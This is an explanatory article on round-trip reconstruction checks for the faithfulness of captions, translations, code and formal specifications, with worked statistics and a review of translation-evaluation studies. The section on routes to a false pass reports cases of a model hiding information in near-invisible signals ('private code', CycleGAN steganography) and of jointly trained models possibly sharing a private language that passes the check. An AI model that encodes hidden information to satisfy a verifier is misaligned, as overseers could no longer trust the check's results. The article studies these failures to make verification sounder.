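# Round-trip reconstruction through a second generative model as a faithfulness check

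## How a round-trip check works

Models that caption photographs, translate text or summarise documents sometimes leave things out or make things up. A round-trip check is one way to catch such errors. A second model tries to reconstruct the original input from the first model's output, and a person or a program compares the reconstruction with the original. A large difference suggests an error in either the first model's output or the reconstruction.

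Suppose a photograph shows a dog asleep on a sofa, and a captioning model describes it as "a dog and a cat sleeping on a sofa". A text-to-image model receives the caption but not the photograph, and generates a picture of a dog and a cat on a sofa. An object detector finds a dog and a sofa in both pictures but a cat only in the generated one, so the caption probably added the cat.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe nearly this procedure in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. Their detector searches the redrawn picture for each object phrase in the caption, then searches the photograph for whatever it found. If a phrase matches a region of the redrawn picture but nothing in the photograph, the detector counts it as invented. Because the search starts from the caption's words, it ignores objects that the text-to-image model adds unprompted,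 such as a lamp. Where a phrase matches in both pictures, the system compares the two regions to catch wrong colours and other attributes. It also compares the direction from one object to another to catch a "left" that should be "right". The system redraws each caption four times because text-to-image models of this kind start from random noise and produce a different picture each time.

Redrawing the picture adds less than it seems to when checking only for the cat, because a detector could look for a cat directly in the photograph. The second picture is more useful for checking attributes and positions, because the detector needs a picture generated from the caption to compare with the photograph.

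### The parts of the check

The photograph is the *source*, x. The captioning model is the *generator* and its caption is the *output*, y. The text-to-image model is the *reconstructor*, and the picture it paints is the *reconstruction*, x̂. Whatever decides how well x̂ matches x is the *comparator*: an object detector in this case, elsewhere a similarity score, a test suite, a judge model or a person. The comparator measures a distance d, and the check accepts the output if that distance falls below a *threshold*, τ:

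x → y → x̂, accept y if d(x, x̂) < τ

The reconstructor must receive only y, never x, so x̂ can resemble x only because of information in y or because of what the reconstructor would have guessed anyway. Such guesses can make a reconstruction succeed even when y is wrong.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, write the round trip as y = M(x) and x̂ = M⁻¹(y). They measure similarity, sim(x̂, x), instead of distance, so higher is better. Both models choose their words partly at random, so the result can vary from one trip to the next. Their score is therefore the expected value of sim(x̂, x) over the outputs M might produce and the reconstructions M⁻¹ might return for each output. They estimate it from three outputs per source and one reconstruction per output.

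Many published checks report a score without setting a threshold τ, and any threshold they do set is a working convention. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, translate English statements about a program's behaviour into a formal language, have a model describe each formal version in English, and drop any version whose description scores below 0.6 out of 1 against the original statement. In their example about inserting an element into a list, one formal version covered only positions "less than the list size", which misses insertion at the end. It scored 0.525, so the system dropped it. Another version had a stray parenthesis and would not compile, yet it scored a perfect 1, presumably because the parenthesis didn't affect the reconstructor's description. A separate compilation test caught the error.

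### Four common forms

A round-trip check can test an image captioning model by turning its caption back into an image and comparing that image with the original. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (Cui, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes one version. The source is an image, the generator is the captioning model under test, and the reconstructor is a text-to-image model used without further training. The comparator compares the two images' raw pixels, the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them, and the objects they contain, including each object's position and depth. A small network fitted to human ratings combines these comparisons into one score. The pixel comparison probably adds little, because a redrawn dog, for example, almost never lines up with the photographed one.

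In back-translation, the source is a passage, usually in English, and the generator is a human or machine translator. A second translator, who has not seen the source, translates the result back into the original language, and the comparator compares this text with the source. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) use a judge model as the comparator and score its findings on MQM, a standard scale for translation errors. By convention, a translation that scores above 80 is fit for use, and one that scores below 80 goes to a human reviewer.

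For code, the round trip goes from program to description and back to program. Allamanis and colleagues cut a stretch of code out of a file and have a model describe it in at most 128 characters. They put the description in the gap as a to-do comment, and the same model, given a fresh prompt, writes the missing code. The comparator is the project's own unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. Comparison is easiest in this form of the four, because two programs can look nothing alike and still pass the same tests.

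Summaries fit this pattern less well. A model rebuilding a long newspaper article from two sentences would have to invent most of it, so a poor match would reveal nothing about the summary's faithfulness. Checks on summaries therefore test individual claims or questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, have one model write twenty questions from the summary and another answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The answers from the summary serve as the reconstruction, and the comparator measures how many words they share with the answers from the source. In their rugby example, the summary credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the article credited Joel Moon, so the two answers to "Who scored their first try of the season?" did not match.

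### Round trip or direct check

One advantage of a round-trip check is that it needs only the source, with no reference answer. The older way to score a caption or translation is to compare it with one written by a person. Those references cost money, and the comparison gives lower scores to good outputs that use different words.

A round trip also moves the comparison into one language or one medium. Cui and colleagues argue that models which represent images and text together still keep the two somewhat apart, so scores that compare an image with text can be unreliable on the number and positions of objects. Comparing two images avoids this. For translation, Skorobogat and colleagues point out that the judge reads only English, and so need not be better at the foreign language than the model under test. Sinaiko and Brislin made a similar argument in *Evaluating Language Translations* (1973).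 They studied translations of a helicopter maintenance manual into Vietnamese, and said the method's advantage was that the evaluator did not have to know Vietnamese.

The main alternative is a *direct check*, in which one model receives the source and the output together and judges whether they agree. *MEMOIR* (2026), a system for managing the long-term memory of AI agents, includes a typical one, in which the model receives a digest with the memory entries it condenses and must give a one-word verdict, faithful or unfaithful. A direct check takes a single step and has no reconstructor whose mistakes could affect the result.

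In a direct check, reading the source can bias the model towards finding a match, according to Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *claimcheck*. They test whether a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program must guarantee, matches an English requirement. A model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to be about sorting and leans towards finding that it is. In their tool, one model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. The tool outscored the direct check in all four formal languages they tried. But in a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the lead over a well-prompted direct check almost disappeared with the strongest judge, so withholding information may help partly because it compensates for weak judges.

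### Kinds of error and how to count them

An output is *faithful* when the source supports everything in it. Content the source does not support is *unsupported content*, which most of the literature calls hallucination. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a hospital summary that includes "leg ultrasound negative" when nothing in the record supports it. The entry is unsupported even if the patient did have the scan. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a corresponding distinction for image captions, between objects that are definitely not in the picture and objects whose presence nobody can confirm from it.

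An *omission* is something in the source that the output leaves out, such as the sofa when the caption says only "a sleeping dog". Some forms of the check penalize omissions and others don't. Given the shorter caption, a text-to-image model might put the dog on a lawn, and the mismatch would count against the caption. The question method of Wang and colleagues would not penalize the missing sofa, because any summary that contains a subset of the source's information gets full marks. To catch omissions, the questions have to come from the source instead of the summary. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes QuestEval, a method that generates questions from both. Whether omissions matter depends on the task. The *MEMOIR* prompt explicitly allows them, since a digest is supposed to be shorter than its source.

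The check can go wrong in two ways. In an example from Sinaiko and Brislin, an English instruction to carry out a test "in flight station" came back from Vietnamese as "while in flight". If the Vietnamese was right and the back-translator made a mistake, rejecting the translation would be a *false alarm*, in which the check rejects a faithful output. If the Vietnamese did mean "while in flight", a back-translator who knew aircraft maintenance might still have written "flight station" because nothing else made sense. The two English texts would then match, and the mechanics would get the bad translation. This would be a *false pass*, in which the check accepts an unfaithful output. Sinaiko and Brislin warned of both errors and advised always using other tests alongside back-translation.

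*Correlation*, one of the standard measures researchers use to judge these checks, is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. In *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) redrew images from 1,000 captions and found a correlation of −0.63 between the similarity of the original and redrawn images and the rate of invented objects in the caption. Captions with more invented objects tended to produce less similar images, but a correlation of this size leaves room for many exceptions.

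*Precision* is the share of the outputs flagged by a check that are unfaithful. *Recall* is the share of the unfaithful outputs that the check flags. If 20 captions in 100 contain an invented object and a check flags 25 captions, 15 of which contain one, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Some papers instead calculate these figures for the outputs that pass. Liu and colleagues, for example, report precision over the formalisations their system returns, so high precision means few false passes. Amster and colleagues use *macro recall*, the average of the recall on faithful items and the recall on unfaithful ones, so a check that accepts everything scores 50%.

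### Where the idea came from

Translators checked their work by translating it back well before anyone studied the practice. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes a survey researcher in Laos in the early 1960s who could find nobody competent to translate from English into Lao. He used Thai as an intermediate language in both directions and rewrote the English where the back-translation differed from the original.

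Later researchers refer back to Richard Brislin's 1970 article, *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*. Brislin had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, with ten languages between them, translate or back-translate six essays. Raters then listed every difference between the two English versions that might change the meaning. He also applied the procedure to a psychological questionnaire. According to Coulthard, translating it into Chamorro took three rounds and more than 200 hours, with the English original revised along the way. Brislin wrote only that identical versions "suggest" an equivalent translation, and he considered it a more direct test to have bilinguals compare the original with the translation. Back-translation nevertheless became the usual standard for health questionnaires.

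Programmers use the same idea in property-based testing, to which Allamanis and colleagues trace their method. A developer states a rule that must hold for any input, such as that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the same file. The comparison is limited because a language model, unlike a decompressor, guesses when it reconstructs the original.

Machine learning adopted the round trip mainly as a training method. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) wanted to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras without any matched pairs to learn from. A network trained only to produce convincing zebras can ignore the horse in the original photograph. So they trained two networks together, G from horses to zebras and F from zebras to horses, and added a penalty, the *cycle-consistency loss*, for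 the difference between a horse photograph x and its reconstruction F(G(x)), with a matching penalty for the opposite direction. They compared this to translating a sentence from English into French and back. Because the generator and the reconstructor learn together, they can adapt to each other, which Brislin's translators, working separately, had much less chance to do. *CycleCap* (2026) keeps the reconstructor fixed and trains only the captioning model, with a higher reward the more closely the redrawn image resembles the original.

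## What a successful reconstruction can prove

When a reconstruction matches the source, either the output carried information about the source or the reconstructor guessed well. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, give an inequality that separates the two:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|y)]

X is a source drawn at random from some collection, such as the photographs in a test set, and Y is the output that the generator produces from it. Lowercase x and y are one particular source and its output. H(X) is the *entropy* of the sources, roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers (bits) needed to identify one. I(X;Y) is the *mutual information*, the number of those bits that the output supplies. q(x|y) is the probability that the reconstructor, given y, assigns to the true source x. Its base-2 logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability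 falls. E is the average over all the sources and outputs.

The proof starts from the exact value of I(X;Y), which is H(X) + E[log p(x|y)], where p(x|y) is the true probability that the source was x, given that this generator produced y. On average, no set of probabilities gets a better logarithmic score than the true ones, so replacing p with q cannot raise the total. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives the shortfall as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A poor reconstructor therefore underestimates the information in the output, and one whose q equals p gives the exact figure.

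Suppose each picture shows a cup either to the left or to the right of a plate, equally often. H(X) is then 1 bit. If the captions mention the position and the reconstructor always gives 90% probability to the true arrangement, the average logarithm is −0.15 and the captions carry at least 0.85 bits. If the captions don't mention it, the reconstructor can only give 50% to each side, and the bound is zero.

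If the cup is now on the left in 95% of the pictures, a reconstructor that ignores the caption and always draws it there will match the source 95 times in 100. But H(X) is now only 0.29 bits, and the bound for a reconstructor that assigns "left" a probability of 95% every time is again zero. Unlike a plain match rate or similarity score, the inequality discounts whatever the reconstructor could have guessed without the caption. For photographs or documents, H(X) is usually unknown, so the discount can't be computed. Poole and colleagues point out that we can still compare how much two outputs reveal about the same sources, because H(X) is the same for both.

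Most checks use a finished reconstruction instead of probabilities. The same reasoning applies because the reconstructor makes x̂ from y alone, so x̂ cannot contain more information about x than y does. Researchers still use the bound to justify reconstruction as a measure of preserved information. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), for example, uses it to train AI agents whose internal concepts should retain the overall state of their environment. However, the bound concerns averages, and a high average does not guarantee that any single caption is faithful.

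A representation can also carry information without being true. In one of Barber and Agakov's experiments, seven on/off units encoded 196-value images of the digits 1 and 8, and a decoder rebuilt the images from repeated samples of the units. The units carried information about the digit, but their values weren't claims about it that a reader could call right or wrong.

### Swapped labels

In the earlier example, the cup is on the left half the time. If the captioning model writes "right" whenever the cup is on the left and "left" whenever it is on the right, a reconstructor that reverses the swap still draws every picture correctly. Then q(x|y) is always 1, and the bound reaches its maximum of 1 bit, even though every caption is wrong.

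A reconstructor that interpreted these captions as ordinary English would do badly. If it assigned 10% probability to the true arrangement each time, the bound would be −2.3 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. The captions would still carry the full 1 bit. A failed reconstruction therefore proves only that this reconstructor didn't recover the information, not that the information is missing.

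The swap doesn't change mutual information, which depends only on which outputs go with which sources. Poole and colleagues call it "reparameterization-invariant", meaning that any reversible renaming of the outputs leaves it unchanged. With five labels, such as "left", "right", "in front", "behind" and "on top", there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 one-to-one ways to assign the words to the relations. All 120 are reversible, but only one is correct, and 44 get every label wrong.

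Asking more questions about the same scene doesn't necessarily expose a relabelling. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) asked five models where objects would be from viewpoints the models had not seen, then tested whether any single arrangement of the objects could satisfy all the answers. It scored this separately from accuracy because a set of answers can be coherent and wrong. The models often failed the test, so it does catch errors. But it can't catch a model that swaps both "left" with "right" and "in front" with "behind" throughout, because those answers describe the same scene turned through 180 degrees, which is just as possible. It can expose a swap of "left" and "right" alone, because a quarter turn of the viewpoint exchanges left and right with front and behind.

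### What singles out the correct mapping

The same problem appears in the theory of cycle-consistent training, where researchers ask whether a mapping is *identifiable*, meaning that only one mapping satisfies the training conditions. The cycle-consistency loss of Zhu and colleagues rules out many bad mappings, but it does not rule out a consistent shuffle that one network makes and the other undoes.

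Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, illustrate this with networks that turn pictures of handbags into shoes of a similar style and back. Suppose the networks turn every striped bag into a checkerboard shoe, every checkerboard bag into a striped shoe, and reverse this on the way back. Both patterns still appear among the shoes, and every bag returns with its own pattern. In symbols, let G map bags to shoes, F map shoes to bags, and Π be a shuffle of the shoes that Π⁻¹ undoes. Then

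F(Π⁻¹(Π(G(x)))) = F(G(x)) = x

If Π exchanges only shoes that are about equally common, the shuffled set also looks as realistic as before. A follow-up paper, *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2018), shows that such a pair can score exactly zero on every part of the training loss. More unpaired data doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect knowledge of both collections.

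Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, showed that there are as many perfect solutions as symmetries, where a symmetry is a reversible rearrangement of the items that leaves their overall distribution unchanged. This is because applying a symmetry to a perfect solution gives a perfect solution, and any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one symmetry. Leaving every item in place is always a symmetry, and others exist whenever the data vary continuously, as photographs do in size and lighting, or whenever two items are equally common.

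Moriakov and colleagues also showed that networks can learn the wrong solution. They trained CycleGAN, the system of Zhu and colleagues, to translate images of digits into images of digits, where the natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged. The networks instead learned to permute the digits, for example turning a 2 into a 6 and a 6 into a 2. In a second experiment, on brain scans, flipping the output images horizontally made little difference to the basic training loss but clearly changed how well they matched the real scans. Such a flip would put a tumour on the wrong side of the brain. They advise against using CycleGAN for critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two kinds of image differ substantially.

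*AlignFlow* (2019) concludes that the problem remains even for networks that are invertible by design. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) makes the related point that neither invertibility nor a realistic set of outputs guarantees that a particular item keeps its meaning.

Yet these methods often find the intended mapping, and something besides the round trip must explain that. Galanti and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the explanation is simplicity, because a small network cannot represent most shuffles. Their toy example maps one line segment onto another. Infinitely many mappings satisfy the training conditions, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only the straight mapping and its mirror image, so simplicity does not rule out the left-right swap.

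One known correct pair can settle that last choice. In the line example, the pair can start from any point except the exact middle, because the two mappings send every other point to different places. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general version in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. They require that each source feature affect only some output features, in a pattern that distinguishes the source features from one another, and they add some technical conditions. A single randomly drawn true pair then identifies the correct mapping with probability one. In practice, they recommend up to ten pairs for images 128 pixels square.

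This matters for the checks in the previous section because they mostly use reconstructors already trained on paired data. A text-to-image model has learned from a vast number of captioned pictures, and most of the captions were written by people who use "left" to mean left, so a wholesale relabelling is unlikely to pass. The theorems also assume exactly reversible mappings, and captions are far from reversible. The errors still likely to cancel are narrower ones that the generator and the reconstructor both learned, perhaps from the same faulty examples. For this reason, *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) proposes treating a close round-trip match between code and its description as a sign of internal consistency and testing correctness independently. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) similarly warns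 that success "does not guarantee correctness" relative to the original text's meaning.

### Omissions and additions

An omission, such as the missing sofa, removes information from the output, so reconstructions get worse on average. This shows up directly in the score unless the missing detail is easy to guess.

Adding an invented detail to a caption does not reduce the mutual information between the caption and the photograph. If a caption describes the dog and the sofa correctly but adds a cat at random, an ideal reconstructor that modelled this generator's errors would ignore the cat. The check catches the cat only if the reconstructor draws it and the comparator penalises objects that are absent from the source.

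Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, score omitted and added facts separately. Their sources are certificates, which are machine-checkable records showing whether a financial workflow obeys a rule. The generator explains each certificate in English, the reconstructor rebuilds the certificate from the explanation, and a program compares the facts in the two versions. "Soundness" is the share of the rebuilt facts that were in the original, and "completeness" is the share of the original facts that were rebuilt. Suppose a certificate lists five steps. If the explanation leaves one out and the reconstructor returns the other four, soundness is 4/4 and completeness is 4/5. If the explanation adds a sixth step and the reconstructor returns all six, soundness is 5/6 and completeness is 5/5.

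They argue that the check catches invented steps "by construction", because the reconstructor will rebuild a certificate that contains the invented step. This assumes that the reconstructor keeps the step. If it drops the step because no such step usually occurs at that point, both scores are perfect. The scoring can also mistake omissions for incorrect facts, as it did in 14 of the 42 explanations that failed their check.

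Sometimes the reconstructor has no way to render something the first model added. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that turn satellite images into maps. Real maps have place names, so the networks tend to invent place names that make their maps look realistic. Satellite images have none, so a network translating the map back leaves out the invented names, and the reconstruction can match the source perfectly.

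Text-to-image models add objects unprompted, so penalising every extra object is not a safe remedy either. Kim and colleagues' caption-led search ignores these additions.

### Routes to a false pass and a false alarm

An unfaithful output can pass in four ways:

- In *literal copying*, the output repeats the source instead of expressing its meaning. A word-for-word French version of "it's raining cats and dogs" comes back as the same idiom, though a French reader would picture falling animals.
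- In *repair*, the reconstructor restores the correct content because it expects it. A caption describes a red stop sign as blue, and the text-to-image model paints it red anyway.
- In a *shared error*, the generator and the reconstructor make the same mistake in opposite directions. The generator translates "actually" as the French "actuellement", which means "currently", and the reconstructor turns "actuellement" back into "actually".
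- In a *private code*, the output carries information in a form that people cannot read. A CycleGAN map showed a roof as plain grey, yet the reconstruction restored the black dots on it from a nearly invisible signal, as Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*.

Repair differs from copying, shared errors and private codes because the information does not come from the output. In principle, someone could detect repair by deleting the disputed detail from the output and checking whether the reconstructor still produces the correct version. This test would not reveal the other three, because in those cases the information is in the output.

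False alarms have more ordinary causes. The reconstructor may misread a good output, or random sampling may produce a poor reconstruction on that attempt. The output may properly leave out a detail that the reconstructor then has to invent, as when a caption doesn't mention the colour of the curtains. Or the comparator may count a harmless difference in wording as an error.

Rodriguez and colleagues measured the first of these causes by giving their reconstructor reference explanations known to be correct. It introduced at least one wrong fact in 3.6% of cases. Since 90.0% of their generated explanations passed the check, they conclude that at least 90% were faithful, and probably more. But if more than about a third of the unfaithful explanations passed, the true figure would be below 90%. There is some reason to worry about such false passes, because the generator and the reconstructor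 trained together, and for about half the types of certificate the system tried 37 ways of writing the explanation and kept the one that gave the most complete reconstruction. Rodriguez and colleagues tested for a private language between the two models and report that the reconstructor relied on the visible text, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out subtler forms of adaptation.

Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of four language models shows how hard it can be to tell false passes from false alarms from scores alone. They paired the models in all 16 combinations of generator and reconstructor. Whichever model wrote the explanations, the pass rate was highest when the same model also reconstructed the certificates. Same-model pairs averaged 73.7% and mixed pairs 69.7%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that each model has its own conventions, which other models misread.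 If so, the mixed pairs produced extra false alarms. But the same pattern would appear if a model made the same errors in both roles, because same-model pairs would then produce extra false passes. Deciding between these explanations would require a separate judgement of whether the models' explanations of the certificates are faithful.

### A worked example

How strongly a pass indicates faithfulness depends on how often faithful and unfaithful outputs pass. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them unfaithful, and the check passes 85% of the faithful outputs and 10% of the unfaithful ones. Then 765 faithful and 10 unfaithful outputs pass, so about 1.3% of the passing outputs are unfaithful.

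Now suppose the reconstructor reverses the generator's mistake in half of the unfaithful outputs. Those 50 always pass. The check still catches 90% of the other 50, so 5 of them also pass, for a total of 55. Unfaithful outputs now make up 6.7% of all outputs that pass, about five times the earlier share, even though the same number of faithful outputs pass.

Requiring a pass from a second reconstructor can increase the share of unfaithful outputs among those accepted. If the second reconstructor has the same shared errors as the first but is otherwise independent, it passes 85% of the 765 faithful outputs, or about 650. It also passes all 50 outputs with shared errors and an average of 0.5 of the other 5 unfaithful outputs. The unfaithful share rises to 7.2% because the second check discards 15% of the faithful outputs but only 8% of the unfaithful ones.

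| | Faithful outputs that pass | Unfaithful outputs that pass | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| One check, no shared errors | 765 | 10 | 1.3% |
| One check, shared errors in half the bad cases | 765 | 55 | 6.7% |
| Second check with the same shared errors | 650 | 50.5 | 7.2% |
| Second check without those shared errors | 650 | 5.5 | 0.8% |

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a pass supports faithfulness. It is the probability that a faithful output passes divided by the probability that an unfaithful one does. Without shared errors, the ratio is 85/10, or 8.5, and a pass raises the odds that an output is faithful from 9 to 1 to about 77 to 1. With shared errors, the ratio is 85/55, or about 1.5, and a pass raises the odds only to about 14 to 1. If an output has already passed once, a second check with the same errors has a ratio of about 0.93,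 so passing again slightly lowers the odds that the output is faithful. Among outputs that pass five such checks, 11% would be unfaithful, compared with 10% with no check.

The assumption that half the errors cancel affects the results most. If one in ten did, 19 unfaithful outputs would pass and the bad share would be 2.4%, so anyone using such a check needs a measurement of error overlap for their pair of models. The assumption that the checks are otherwise independent matters less. If the same faithful outputs failed every time, perhaps because they describe scenes that are hard to draw, the second check would discard no more good outputs, and the bad share would fall slightly, to 6.2%. But no number of repetitions would remove the 50 shared errors. The assumption that 100 of the 1,000 outputs are unfaithful doesn't affect the likelihood ratios, but it greatly affects the shares. If half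 of all outputs were unfaithful, 39% of those that passed one check with shared errors would be bad.

If the generator replaces each rejected output, with the same error rate, until 1,000 outputs have passed one check, about 67 of them will be unfaithful if the two models share errors and about 13 if they don't. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In *Fyan* (2026), a system that turns mathematical documents into statements that a computer can verify, a false alarm leads to one more attempt at the statement. After a false pass, the system proves the altered statement and builds later work on it, so every proof that uses it certifies a different theorem from the one in the document.

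## Translation scores compared with human ratings

The worked example had to assume how often faithful and unfaithful outputs pass. Studies of translation come closer to measuring these rates because they compare round-trip scores with separate scores for the *forward translation*, the generator's output before it is translated back. In 2005 the two sets of scores seemed unrelated. By 2026 researchers were reporting near-perfect agreement between round-trip scores and human ratings, but those ratings were of whole models rather than individual translations.

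Much of this research uses BLEU, which scores a text by the words and phrases it shares with a *reference*. The reference is usually a human translation, but in a round trip it is the source itself. BLEU calculates the share of the new text's words that also appear in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference.

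Suppose the source is "the dog is asleep on the sofa" and the round trip returns "the dog is asleep under the sofa". The new sentence shares 6 of its 7 words with the source, 4 of its 6 two-word runs, 2 of its 5 three-word runs and 1 of its 4 four-word runs, so its BLEU score is 0.49 out of 1. "The dog is sleeping on the couch" means the same as the source but scores zero because it shares no four-word run. Versions of BLEU for single sentences adjust the formula to avoid such zeros, but the paraphrase still scores lower than the incorrect sentence.

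### Why the first results were negative

By the early 2000s, people who knew no foreign languages were testing free online translators by translating a text into another language and back. Specialists distrusted the practice but had published almost no measurements of it. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) ran four texts, each about 100 sentences long, through five online systems, using the same system in both directions. This gave 20 pairs of BLEU scores. In each pair, one score compared the forward translation with a human translation, and the other compared the round trip with the source.

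The correlation between the forward and round-trip scores was −0.04. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward score came fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip. The F-score, another measure of word overlap, gave a correlation of 0.61 on the same translations, which Somers considered far too low for choosing a system. A second experiment compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* and weather forecasts, with three hard ones. The forward scores were somewhat higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

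Somers explained this with the phrase "tit for tat". One system translated it into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". Systems of the time translated word by word when they could not analyse a sentence, and a second word-by-word translation recovers most of the original words, which is the literal copying described in the previous section. BLEU made the problem worse by giving credit for the right words even in a somewhat scrambled order. One sentence came back from German beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us", and Somers calculated that it would still have scored 0.59.

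The opposite error also occurred when "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian but came back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

Somers acknowledged using no human ratings. The experiments showed that one word-overlap score did not predict another, and Somers wanted to repeat them with people judging how intelligible the translations were. The choice of score can matter a great deal. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU's rankings of Spanish-to-Esperanto translations matched human judgements little better than chance, while newer metrics that use trained language models did much better.

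Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, had a fluent Korean speaker and Google Translate each translate ten English passages into Korean. Google Translate then translated both versions back into English, and one native English speaker rated how understandable the results were. The ratings of the two English versions correlated at 0.65, and neither set of ratings correlated significantly with BLEU.

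Aiken and Park concluded that a round trip predicts one-way accuracy well. But their one-way translation went from human-written Korean to English. Nobody rated the Korean that Google Translate wrote, which is what a round-trip check is supposed to test. Both English versions also came from the same Korean-to-English system, which may account for part of the correlation.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

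*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) replaced word overlap with two measures of similarity in meaning. Both use a language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. SBERT produces one list per sentence, while BERTScore compares the sentences piece by piece. In one example, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" returned from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th of 1,997, while SBERT and BERTScore both ranked it near the middle.

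Moon and colleagues took their human ratings from WMT, an annual translation competition where people had scored individual translations from 0 to 100. They used each system's average rating as the measure of its quality. For the 22 systems that translated English into German in 2019, they computed round-trip scores with eight back-translators, four of which were versions of one system saved at different stages of its training. The table gives the correlation between round-trip scores and human ratings for some of the eight back-translators.

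| Back-translator | BLEU | SBERT | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Google | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Own system after 100,000 training steps | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Own system after 10,000 training steps | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

A weak back-translator harmed the SBERT scores much less than the BLEU scores. Google's back-translator had the highest translation quality of the eight, as measured by BLEU, but Microsoft's gave slightly higher correlations on every measure. Moon and colleagues suspect that some back-translators, especially those trained only on the competition's own data, repair mistakes in the forward translation. If a forward translation shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", such a back-translator may restore the full name, making a poor system look more like a good one.

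English to German was one of the best cases. For translations from English into eight languages, round-trip scores had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.67 using SBERT and 0.65 using BERTScore. The correlations were 0.41 and 0.34 for English to Lithuanian, and only 0.26 and 0.07 for English to Chinese. The round-trip averages were still higher than the 0.44 average for YiSi-2, a direct check, but lower than the 0.91 average for BLEU with a human reference.

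The results were much weaker for single sentences, where the test was whether the round-trip score ranked two translations in the same order as the human ratings. With BERTScore, the average Kendall correlation was 0.27 out of English and 0.12 into English. These correlations correspond to choosing the better translation about 63% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. From German to English, the correlation was slightly negative. Even BLEU with a human reference reached only 0.37 and 0.22.

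### Single sentences and averages

A score can rank systems well and still be unreliable for any one sentence. The return translation may add a mistake or repair one, and the comparator may score a paraphrase incorrectly. If these errors raise scores as often as they lower them, they largely cancel when scores are averaged over many sentences.

Suppose every translation by system A deserves 80 points out of 100 and every translation by system B deserves 75. Suppose also that the round-trip score for each sentence differs from the deserved score by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows how often A, the better system, would get the higher average score. The last column assumes that B also gains 10 points on every sentence by copying words.

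| Sentences averaged | Standard deviation of each average | A scores higher | A scores higher if B gains 10 points from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 2 | 96% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With 1,000 sentences the ranking is almost certain to be right, but the individual scores are no more accurate than before. If the check accepted everything that scored above 70, a translation that should score only 50 would still pass 16% of the time. The first row of the table applies to someone who back-translates one message before sending it.

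Averaging over more sentences doesn't remove an error that consistently favours one system, and in the last column it makes the wrong ranking more certain. Word-by-word translation could have caused such an error in Somers's experiments, since the weakest translations gained the most from the round trip.

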